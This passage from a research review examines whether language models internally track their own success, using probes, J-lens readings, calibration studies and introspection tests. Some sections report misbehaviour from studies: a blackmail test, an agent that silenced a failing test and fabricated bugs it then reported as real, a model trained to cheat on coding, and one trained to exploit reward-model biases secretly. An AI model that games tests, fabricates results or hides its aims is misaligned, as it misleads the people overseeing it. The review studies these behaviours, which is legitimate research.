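The model uses much the same emotion vectors for the Assistant as for other speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues built new vectors from dialogues in which they varied the emotions of a human and an AI assistant separately. The vectors for the Assistant's emotions during its own turns closely matched those for the human's emotions during the human's turns. The model used a different set of vectors for the emotions of whoever wasn't speaking. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result.

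The blackmail test shows how this can mislead someone monitoring the vectors. The "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, before the model started considering blackmail. The same reading could indicate the executive's desperation or the Assistant's, depending on where in the text it appears.

The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the current text more than any lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they track the child's fear and may return to tracking the Assistant's reactions afterwards. The researchers tried to find a more lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 with 39% to 83% accuracy, depending on the kind of dialogue. But on ordinary documents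 it gave its strongest readings on passages with little emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

A running estimate of success needs to carry over from one step to the next. The model could do this without a constant signal by using attention to retrieve earlier reactions when they become relevant, but the emotion vectors alone don't show that it does.

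### Do reactions specific to the Assistant conflict with this?

The J-lens results suggest that post-training leads the model to represent the Assistant differently from other characters. The objection "BUT" after an unwanted choice and the failure words in the thought-suppression test were much more common in the post-trained model than in the base model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contrasts such results with the emotion study, where the Assistant seemed to be one character among many.

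The two findings mostly don't conflict, because a model can use the same representation for every character and still learn to activate it in new situations. In the emotion study, for example, a user reported feeling great after taking a dangerous overdose of Tylenol, and activation of the "terrified" vector rose while the model was still reading the message. The user wasn't terrified, so the vector, though built from stories about other people, was tracking an assessment of the danger.

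The studies also measured the models at different positions. The emotion study compared the base and post-trained models at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two models' J-lens reactions to bereaved users and unnoticed hazards differed mainly while the models were still reading the user's message, so similar emotion readings at the colon are roughly what we would expect.

Stories about many characters are well suited to finding what the characters share, so Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out representations specific to the Assistant that their method missed. One could test this by giving the post-trained model a story in which a human narrator tries not to think about a bridge. If "damn" appeared as often for the narrator as for the Assistant, the reaction would probably come from general knowledge of characters. If it appeared only for the Assistant, post-training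 would have added something that imitation alone doesn't explain.

### Training on text about behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from models that their developers had already trained. A stronger test is to train a model on commentary and see whether its internal activity changes.

One such test used a model that researchers had trained to cheat. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning on coding, and then used RLHF to make it safer. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the model after each stage, as it began to answer 40 ordinary programming requests. The lens almost never showed words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in a version that had skipped all these stages, but they were already common after fine-tuning on the documents. They became more common after the coding stage and less common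 after the safety stage. Training on text about cheating was therefore enough to bring these concepts into the model's work on harmless tasks.

In a second experiment, called counterfactual reflection training, the researchers tried to improve a model's behaviour by training only what it would write if interrupted. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

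The researchers gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and asked it to write a reflection of a few paragraphs applying them to the task. In one case, the model had silenced a failing test by replacing a function with a line that returned "False", and it described this as deceptive in its reflection. The researchers then removed the principles and fine-tuned Haiku to produce the reflections. Only the reflection's tokens counted towards the training loss, so Haiku was never directly trained to behave better on the task itself.

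The main test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and created one by editing the code. The researchers asked Haiku for a brief progress report, without asking it to reflect, and another model scored the report's dishonesty from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). A second benchmark had 100 roleplay scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive, for example by overstating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees.

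After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent on the J-lens lists from before the model wrote anything. The researchers then removed the vectors for these and related words from both versions of Haiku (176 vectors for the first benchmark and 63 for the second). The table gives the average dishonesty scores.

| Model | Fabricated bugs | Fabricated bugs, vectors removed | Roleplay | Roleplay, vectors removed |
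|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. The trained model's honesty there seems to depend on concepts that the reflections activated. The roleplay result is weaker, because removing the vectors made both models more dishonest and shrank the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in roleplay must have come from something else.

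The reflection training used no reward, so imitating written commentary is enough to make concepts active in new situations, where they affect what a model does when nobody asks it to comment. Before this training, Haiku could already write about honesty and had gone through Anthropic's full post-training. It also wrote the reflections itself. The experiment doesn't show that performance signals usually arise this way, or that human commentary alone would produce them in a base model.

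The concepts were also about honesty, not success. A closer test would be to interrupt a model during mathematics problems, ask how the attempt is going, and train it on written answers to that question. One copy would be trained on accurate assessments and another on the same assessments shuffled between problems. If a probe could then predict success during uninterrupted attempts better in the first copy than in the second, training on commentary would have strengthened a performance signal. If the probe's predictions improved equally in both copies, the cause would more likely be the habit of commenting than the content of the comments.

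## How much does reward itself add?

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts. In the standard theory of RLHF, the score changes the model's probabilities so predictably that anyone with both the trained model and the earlier one can calculate the reward. This doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model itself holds a record of how well it is doing.

### Working backwards to the reward

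The standard objective favours high scores but penalises drift from a reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced:

*maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)*

Here *r(x, y)* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities *π* have moved from the reference model's, and *β* sets the cost of moving. The best possible model has a simple form:

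*π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)*

*Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and *β* is 1. Multiplying the first probability by *e* and the second by 1 gives 1.36 and 0.5, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratio of new to old probability is 0.38 for the first answer and −0.62 for the second. These differ by exactly 1, the difference in reward.

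DPO relies on this relationship. *Lecture 6* of the RLHF Book describes the best policy (the trained model) and the reward model as "two views of the same object". *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) applies the idea to several models. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, combining the log-probabilities of models trained on the old rewards can approximate the model that training on the new reward would produce.

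In each case, however, recovering the reward requires more than one model. A table containing only the numbers 0.73 and 0.27 satisfies the equation. Someone who also had the old table could calculate the difference in reward from the two, but the new table has no entry for it. A trained network could likewise have the right probabilities without any internal variable for reward. Real training also stops short of the best possible model, so the equation holds only approximately.

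The equation is even less helpful for forecasts. If both answers had earned the same reward, whether 1 or 0, their probabilities would have stayed at 0.5. A question the model always gets right would have the same effect as one it always gets wrong, because *Z(x)* cancels any reward that all the answers to a question share. Group relative policy optimization has a similar limitation, since it subtracts the average reward for each question.

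The theory also applies to single tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a model trained with DPO can treat its token scores as estimates of *Q*, the expected reward after choosing a token. In a simplified version that Xu and colleagues use to motivate their search for value neurons, the best model satisfies

*log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ*

where *a* is the next token, *s* is the text so far, *V* is the value before choosing, and *τ* is a temperature. The probabilities depend on how much a token improves the prospects, so adding the same amount to *Q* and *V* changes nothing. I think this gives more reason to expect signals about the next step than signals about the overall chance of success. Xu and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation.

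A reward can be recovered from a model that was never trained on rewards. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that the token scores of any model trained on next-token prediction can provide one. The proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts, and the resulting reward is equivalent to the log-probability of each token. Under that assumption, a base model's reward is high for whatever its training text makes likely, which could include a common mistake.

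### Critics and probes

A critic may be a separate network, and group relative policy optimization has none, but the language model's own activations may contain enough information to replace one. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a small probe on a model's activations and token entropy to predict the average reward a checker would give the model's answers to a question. To keep the probe from using the outcome it is meant to predict, the researchers estimate the baseline for one attempt from the activations of another attempt at the same question.

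Before using the probe in reinforcement learning, they tested it on four models and compared it with a separate critic as large as the model. Two of the four were distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, without reinforcement learning. A probe can therefore look for expected reward in the activations of a model that wasn't itself trained with rewards, though the larger model it imitated was.

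*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a related correlation for human preferences. Responses with similar activations in a model's deep layers tend to receive similar scores from a reward model. The researchers use this correlation to improve reward models, but it is weak evidence for an internal reward signal, because two polite, accurate replies would probably receive similar scores and have similar activations even in a model that had never been trained with rewards.

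### Decoding and reporting by stage

Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can show when a signal becomes easier to detect. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested OLMo-2-7B as a base model and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. In each prompt, they paired several names with one-word tasks, added distracting text, and asked for one name's task. They then tested whether a probe at the end of the question could identify the right task.

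The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. The model's failures fell from 194 in 400 trials to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. So almost all the improvement came before any preference training or reward.

The probe identifies a fact stated in the prompt, not whether the model will succeed, so this isn't a performance signal. Ravulapalli and Chadha also caution that the comparison doesn't establish which stage formed the representation, since fine-tuning may have made an existing one easier to decode. Still, the result shows that it would be misleading to compare only the base model with the final one and credit the difference to reward.

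They also followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted during training fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore removed about half of the apparent loss. Researchers who reuse an old probe after reward training can underestimate how strong the signal still is.

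Preference training mattered much more in an experiment on what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models notice when researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the models' activations. The researchers told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They subtracted the false alarm rate from the correct detection rate, so a model could not score higher just by saying "yes" more often.

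They then trained the SFT checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B in different ways, using 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint, no further training | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 |
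| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

This comparison is unusually clean because it distinguishes between learning from preferences and imitating the preferred text. A different loss that also contrasted the two responses worked about as well as DPO, so the contrast seems to matter more than DPO's exact formula. The results with shuffled and reversed pairs show that the direction of the preferences matters too. The effect persisted when the researchers removed any one type of training data, so it didn't depend on a particular subject.

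The two OLMo experiments are compatible because one measured what a probe could decode and the other measured the model's answers. Preference training may help a model report information it already had. But detecting an artificial change to activations is different from detecting a mistake in a proof, and the researchers didn't test whether DPO helps with the second task. They also varied the training method and the order of the pairs, but not whether people had judged the pairs.

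### More confident mistakes

Output confidence changes at every stage. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked open models 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted an error as confident if its confidence was at least 0.95.

One series of checkpoints starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and follows the Tülu 3 recipe. The first two columns give percentages of all questions. The third, calculated from the first two, gives the share of confident answers that were wrong. First-token entropy is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer words.

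| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.625 |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.818 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.150 |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.936 |

The number of confident errors grew almost fourteenfold, but the models also gave many more confident right answers. At the end, answers with at least 95% confidence were right about 87% of the time, so the models were overconfident, but their confidence was still somewhat informative.

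SFT uses no reward, yet it multiplied confident errors by about four and produced the largest fall in entropy. DPO then added the largest number of confident errors, and RLVR added about another third. So reward seems to extend a change that begins with imitation.

Confident errors followed a different pattern in a second series, Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B. They fell from 0.84% to 0.06% after SFT, then rose to 2.99% after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to longer answers. The SFT model often wrote about ten tokens where the base model wrote three, and ordinary choices between words such as "the" and "a" lowered the average probability. First-token entropy had already fallen from 3.148 to 1.981 after SFT. The rise after DPO therefore overstates how much DPO changed the model's certainty about facts.

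Zephyr's preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of judgements by AI models, so this increase isn't evidence about human feedback either.

### Format, weights and the preference loss

Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat template. Huang and colleagues also gave three instruct models a plain "Q:" and "A:" prompt. The table shows confident errors as a share of all questions.

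| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.28% | 3.88% | 7.32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08% | 0.48% | 2.86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41% | 1.70% | 4.15% |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect. But without the template, only about half of the increase remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen and a seventh in Llama. The base models' prompts also included two worked examples, which the instruct models' plain prompts lacked. The paper's counts also differ between tables. One lists 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3 8B's instruct version with its template, and another lists 924. For these reasons, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

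The best evidence that preference training itself contributes comes from changing the loss. For each pair, DPO increases a margin *Δ*, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The strength of the push is

*β / (1 + exp(βΔ))*

This is half of *β* when the margin is zero and about 2% of *β* when *βΔ* reaches 4, but never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the relevant fact, training can keep increasing the margin by making the model more certain without teaching it anything.

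Mistral 7B was trained for up to ten passes through the preference data, with ordinary DPO and with a version that stops increasing the margin between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a cap. The cap is lower when the reference model is less certain. After eight passes, ordinary DPO gave 2,409 confident errors and 43.8% accuracy, while the capped version gave 1,559 and 47.6%. After one pass, the two versions differed by only 39 confident errors (1,630 against 1,591), so the lack of a cap seems to matter mainly in prolonged training. In Qwen3 8B, margins did not grow uncontrollably under ordinary DPO, and the cap made little difference.

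Higher output confidence doesn't show that the model has lost its internal signs of error. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the model's leading answer through the layers. For confident right and wrong answers alike, the lead over the runner-up stayed small until roughly the last 15% of the network, then grew quickly. The logit lens only shows which words an activation makes more likely, so it could miss a sign of error that doesn't make any alternative more likely. The earlier layers may contain a sign of this kind, or none at all.

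### What a checker's reward changes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared truth vectors) looked for the features that RLVR changes in a small model. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the experiment isolates reinforcement learning from the earlier stages. They saved 13 checkpoints during training on mathematics and extracted one shared list of features from all of them. Because each feature kept the same direction throughout, they were less likely to mistake a moved feature for a new one than researchers who build a separate list for each model.

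Most of the change involved about ten features, and the largest changes were near the end of the network. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. None of the changed features described concerns success or error, but the list was extracted from activations at the end of the prompt, so it could be missing a signal that appears only partway through an attempt.

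The model also appeared to improve more than it did. Short training greatly raised its score from a strict grader, which accepted answers only in the required wrapper, but barely changed its score from a lenient grader, which ignored the format. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations had much the same effect, raising the strict score from 5.0% to 19.2% (the trained model scored 17.5%) and the share of answers in the wrapper from 9.2% to 60.0%.

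If the labels come from a strict grader, a probe of correctness can score well by predicting whether the model will use the wrapper. The probe's accuracy could then change during reinforcement learning even if the model's representation of its mathematics stayed the same.

Longer training had a larger effect, with the lenient score rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning and sampled 64 answers to each from the model as it was before that training. The earlier model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. At least on these problems, reward made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, rather than teaching it new ones. Reward could also strengthen an existing performance signal in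 this way. For example, Lugoloobi and Russell's probes for human-rated difficulty already worked before RLVR and improved during it.

### Rewarding cheating, then discouraging it

The model that researchers trained to cheat on programming tasks is a rare case where the effects of two kinds of reward can be seen in sequence. As described earlier, deception-related words were already on its J-lens lists after training on documents. They became more common with reinforcement learning on code and less common with RLHF. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used two kinds of coding requests. Half showed the model a test its code had to pass, and the other half asked for a function for the user's own system, so there was no test to cheat.

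In one example, a user asked for a function to check credit card numbers. When the researchers started the reply with "I", the version without any of this training had words such as "code" and "request" near the top of its list, while the three later versions had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The signal was weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply, and it was absent on requests unrelated to coding.

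Reinforcement learning on code and RLHF presumably had opposite effects because they rewarded different behaviour. But no version went through the coding stage without the documents, so we can't tell whether reward alone would have produced the same words. The RLHF stage shows only how human feedback changed a model that had already learned to cheat. The words also concern deception, which a model can represent whether or not its code works.

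A second model in the same study comes closer to representing reward by name. Researchers had trained it to believe that reward models have particular biases, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and to satisfy those biases secretly. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on its J-lens lists even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never on the lists for a version without this training.

But a model can represent the idea of reward in its activations without estimating how much reward its answer will get. The words also appeared on neutral questions, though less often than on requests where a bias applied. Researchers could test for an estimate by giving the model several replies to the same request and checking whether the strength of "reward" in its activations rises with the scores its supposed reward model would give them.

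### Searching for learned feedback

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to decode feedback from fine-tuned models. (This is not the Marks who wrote about the persona selection model.) The paper defines a learned feedback pattern as activity that a model acquires during RLHF and that helps it do well on the fine-tuning task. The team trained models of 70 to 160 million parameters with proximal policy optimization to write positive continuations of film reviews. The reward was the sum of human ratings of individual words, so "great" earned more than "weak".

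The researchers extracted features from the five layers that fine-tuning had changed most and trained a probe to estimate each word's implied reward. For the probe's targets, they measured how far the activations moved when they replaced a neutral word with a positive or negative one. For example, they could replace "okay" with "great" in "That movie was okay".

The probe's estimates barely matched the real word ratings. The best Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of words, was 0.093. Ignoring ties, this means the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better at the simpler task of telling positive words from negative ones, giving the right sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. Its estimates were also better for words the fine-tuned model wrote often, which makes sense if the feedback mainly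 affects words the model tries during training.

In two further tasks, the researchers used DPO to make models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. One task used Anthropic's human preference data, so it is one of the few tests here that involve human judgements of whole responses. Probes were at least 99.8% accurate at distinguishing text the training favoured from text it discouraged.

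That near-perfect score doesn't show that the models had learned the feedback. The probes separated texts that another model had rewritten to be more or less harmful, and a base model's activations might separate them just as well. In the sentiment task, Marks and colleagues compared their probe with a regression with random weights, not with the same kind of probe on the base model. Removing features that GPT-4 had linked to the sentiment task lowered the average reward in two of the three models, with the larger drop from 1.95 to 1.69. These features therefore help produce positive text, but they may have done so before fine-tuning too.

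Even a clean result would concern the quality of a text, not the model's own chance of success. To isolate what human feedback adds, researchers would need to train three copies of one SFT model on the same prompts, one with rewards from human raters, one with rewards from a checker and one with random rewards. The random copy is necessary because even spurious rewards raised accuracy in work that Du and colleagues cite. Researchers could then fit new probes to each copy and test them on answers where the raters and the checker disagree, such as fluent solutions with a wrong final number. If human reward had created or redirected a performance signal, the probes should rate those solutions higher in the copy trained on human reward than in the other two.

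## Can models report what these signals contain?

A model's activations can encode a fairly accurate estimate of its chance of being right even when the model states a very different one. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to answer 1,000 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. On the 100 questions with the lowest stated confidence, that confidence averaged 67.5%, but only 14.1% of the answers were right. A linear probe that read the model's activations just before each answer gave an average estimate of 19.1% for those questions.

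### Why the stated number can differ

When a model states its confidence as "85", it picks a token that its training made likely in that position, and that choice may not depend on the activations a probe would use. Human writers' habits, example responses and raters' preferences all affect which number the model writes. In RLVR, the checker usually scores only the answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model writes 30 or 95 beside it.

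In 2023, OpenAI reported that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less closely afterwards. Many users of today's models can't see these probabilities and have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

Models usually state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from small Qwen, Gemma and OLMo reasoning models. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

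Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence tracks. Four instruction-tuned models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, Kumaran showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran hadn't told the models about this choice when they rated their confidence.

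Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model, questions and rating scale. The probabilities of the answer options did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. But stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC between these two predictions was 0.13 for a ten-label scale and 0.20 for a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 0.02 for the option probabilities.

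This difference could arise even if stated confidence contained only information about correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, the rating will predict that decision perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be explained by the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted the model's later decision but predicted correctness barely better than chance.

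In two Gemma models, activations immediately after an answer predicted whether the model would withhold it, before any mention of withholding. The direction for this decision was nearly at right angles to the direction for correctness, so an activation can be high on one and low on the other. This suggests how a model's decision to withhold an answer can differ from its internal signal of whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

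Kumaran's results explain how a post-trained model can be ready to commit to an answer even when its activations indicate that the answer is doubtful. The experiments included no base models, so they don't show which stage of training produces this mismatch.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the confidence estimated by a probe. They first fitted the probe to the model's answers to 10,000 trivia questions, using its activations at the last token before each answer, after it had finished its written reasoning. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's calibration error for Qwen3-14B was between 0.014 and 0.078, compared with 0.178 to 0.661 for the model's stated confidence.

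They then had the reasoning model write 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. For example, one question was about the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with a confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed the 85 to 66 both in the reasoning and after the answer, without changing any other words. A second model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to a 35.

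Finally, they trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses with supervised fine-tuning. After that, the model could state its confidence without the probe. The table gives the calibration error of the stated confidence for the original model and for models trained in different ways.

| Model | Trivia questions, as in training | Three other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
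| Base model, trained on unedited responses | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Base model, trained on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Reasoning model, trained on the probe's scores | 0.031 | 0.135 |
| Base model, trained on the probe's scores | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Base model, trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

Training on unedited responses changed little, so the improvement comes from the edited numbers. Accuracy on the trivia questions was about 75% with or without the edits.

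The third row is surprising because training on the share of correct samples worked less well than training on the probe's score, even though the share is a better estimate of the model's chance of success. With ten samples per question, the share's typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the probe. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state the probe's score because its activations already contain the information. The share of correct samples partly reflects things the activations don't contain, which the model can only memorise one question at a time.

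Two findings support this explanation. First, the trained models' stated confidence on training questions correlated more strongly with the probe's scores (0.920) than with the measured shares (0.858). Second, when the researchers combined the probe's ranking of the responses with the spread of values from the measured shares, calibration error on the three other question sets was 0.145, much closer to the result with the probe's own scores. The explanation depends on the base model representing the same information as the reasoning model the probe was fitted to. If so, post-training left the base model's information about its knowledge largely in place, and a short round of fine-tuning was enough to connect that information to the model's stated confidence.

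The model learned to report mainly which questions it can answer. When it gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. This is probably why giving every response to a question the same score worked at least as well as scoring each response separately.

The trained model also inherits the probe's mistakes, because it learns to report the probe's signal. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders, the original model stated 89% confidence, the probe gave 67%, and the trained model stated 69%.

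### When reward fails to change the number

Reinforcement learning can also target confidence directly. One reward for doing so is

*R = z − (c − z)²*

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95 but only 0.09 at 0.3. On average, a model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right.

Xi and colleagues tried several versions of this on the reasoning model before they turned to supervised fine-tuning, and none shifted its stated confidence. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They tuned these runs only lightly, so the results don't rule out that the reward can work. They note that the researchers who introduced it reported a calibration error of 0.06 on trivia questions, though with a different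 model and training data.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures, which is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model actually writes. If the model writes confidence *cᵢ* with probability *πᵢ*, the push towards that number is

*πᵢ (uᵢ − J)*

where *uᵢ* is the average reward for writing it and *J* is the model's current average reward, counting only the part that depends on confidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly but writes 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 2%. The average reward is −0.63 for writing 0.95 and −0.21 for writing 0.3, so the lower number is clearly better. But the push towards it is only about 0.008. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, some 13 times as strong. With 32 attempts at the question, as in the runs by Xi and colleagues, there is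 also a 52% chance that none of them contains the lower number.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with this reward and found that calibration error fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted its confidence between a few high values until they matched its average accuracy, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

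As a remedy, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole scale. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 15 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.65 and its wrong ones 0.15. This stage improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested. So the high, flat numbers in the earlier runs may reflect the model's writing habits more than what its activations contain.

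### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can report on more than its confidence. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces nine tasks in which a model answers questions about its own behaviour, and checks the answers by running the model. In some tasks, the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer. In others, it estimates how often its code would contain a certain feature, or how likely it is to answer a question correctly.

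In one case, GPT-5.5 correctly answered a school mathematics problem with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, it answered 622 in nine of ten attempts. But when they showed it both prompts and asked whether its answer would differ, it answered no.

Raw scores on such tasks can be misleading because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual question. On the resulting scale, 0 means no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

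The task on the model's own accuracy is the closest to a performance signal, but it normally shows the model the correct answer. The model must then predict whether it would have given that answer, which is easier than detecting an error without help. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 60% chance of being right on a question it had got wrong in all five attempts.

The researchers then trained three open models with reinforcement learning. For a question about a probability, the reward was

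*1 − (r − g)²*

where *r* is the probability the model reports and *g* is the measured rate. Yes-or-no questions earned 1 or 0, and any reply in the right format earned a bonus of 0.5. The training labels came from the model's behaviour before training.

Training on a mixture of tasks raised all three models' average scores on four held-out question sets. Training on a single task often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on a harder task, predicting how a judge would score a long conversation after an edit, helped Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B but hurt Qwen3 8B.

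The gains were small relative to the full scale. Training Llama only to predict how often an edit would change its answer raised its average over all nine tasks from −0.007 to 0.070. Supervised fine-tuning on the same task lowered the average to −0.069, partly because the model wrote gibberish when a question needed a different kind of reply. Xi and colleagues had more success with supervised fine-tuning, but their model had to give only one kind of report.

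A model's predictions about itself can improve without introspection. If the improvement came from introspection, a model should usually predict itself better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict each other and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although self-prediction had some advantage in the pairing of Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. An earlier study, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, reported evidence of introspection. But its models had trouble predicting behaviour that involved long outputs, such as a story, and training them to predict themselves didn't help with related tasks.

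Models may instead rely on what they have read about language models in general. Quick experiments in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that recent models underestimate their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index combining many benchmarks. Letting models test themselves with code and web access barely changed their estimates. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about their abilities come more from pretraining text about earlier models than from their own behaviour, even after reinforcement learning on huge numbers of difficult tasks. That would be hard to explain if reward left a record of success that the model could consult.

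### Detecting planted concepts

The test that researchers ran on OLMo is more direct. It asks a model whether it notices a concept injected into its activations. Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. To succeed, a model had to report the injection and name the concept before its own text could give the concept away, and it had to remain coherent.

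Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse, and base models scored at or below zero. Lindsey called this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" but concluded that post-training is important for it. The OLMo results also suggested that post-training, specifically DPO, is important.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* ran the same test on the post-trained version of the largest open Llama model. None of the 400 trials succeeded. The model wrote coherent text without mentioning the concept when injections were weak, and repeated the concept in nonsense, such as a long string of "caps", when they were strong. If the model could detect 20% of injections at one of the settings tested, 20 trials at that setting would all fail only about 1% of the time. But the experiment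 used just two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and either limitation could have hidden an ability to detect injections.

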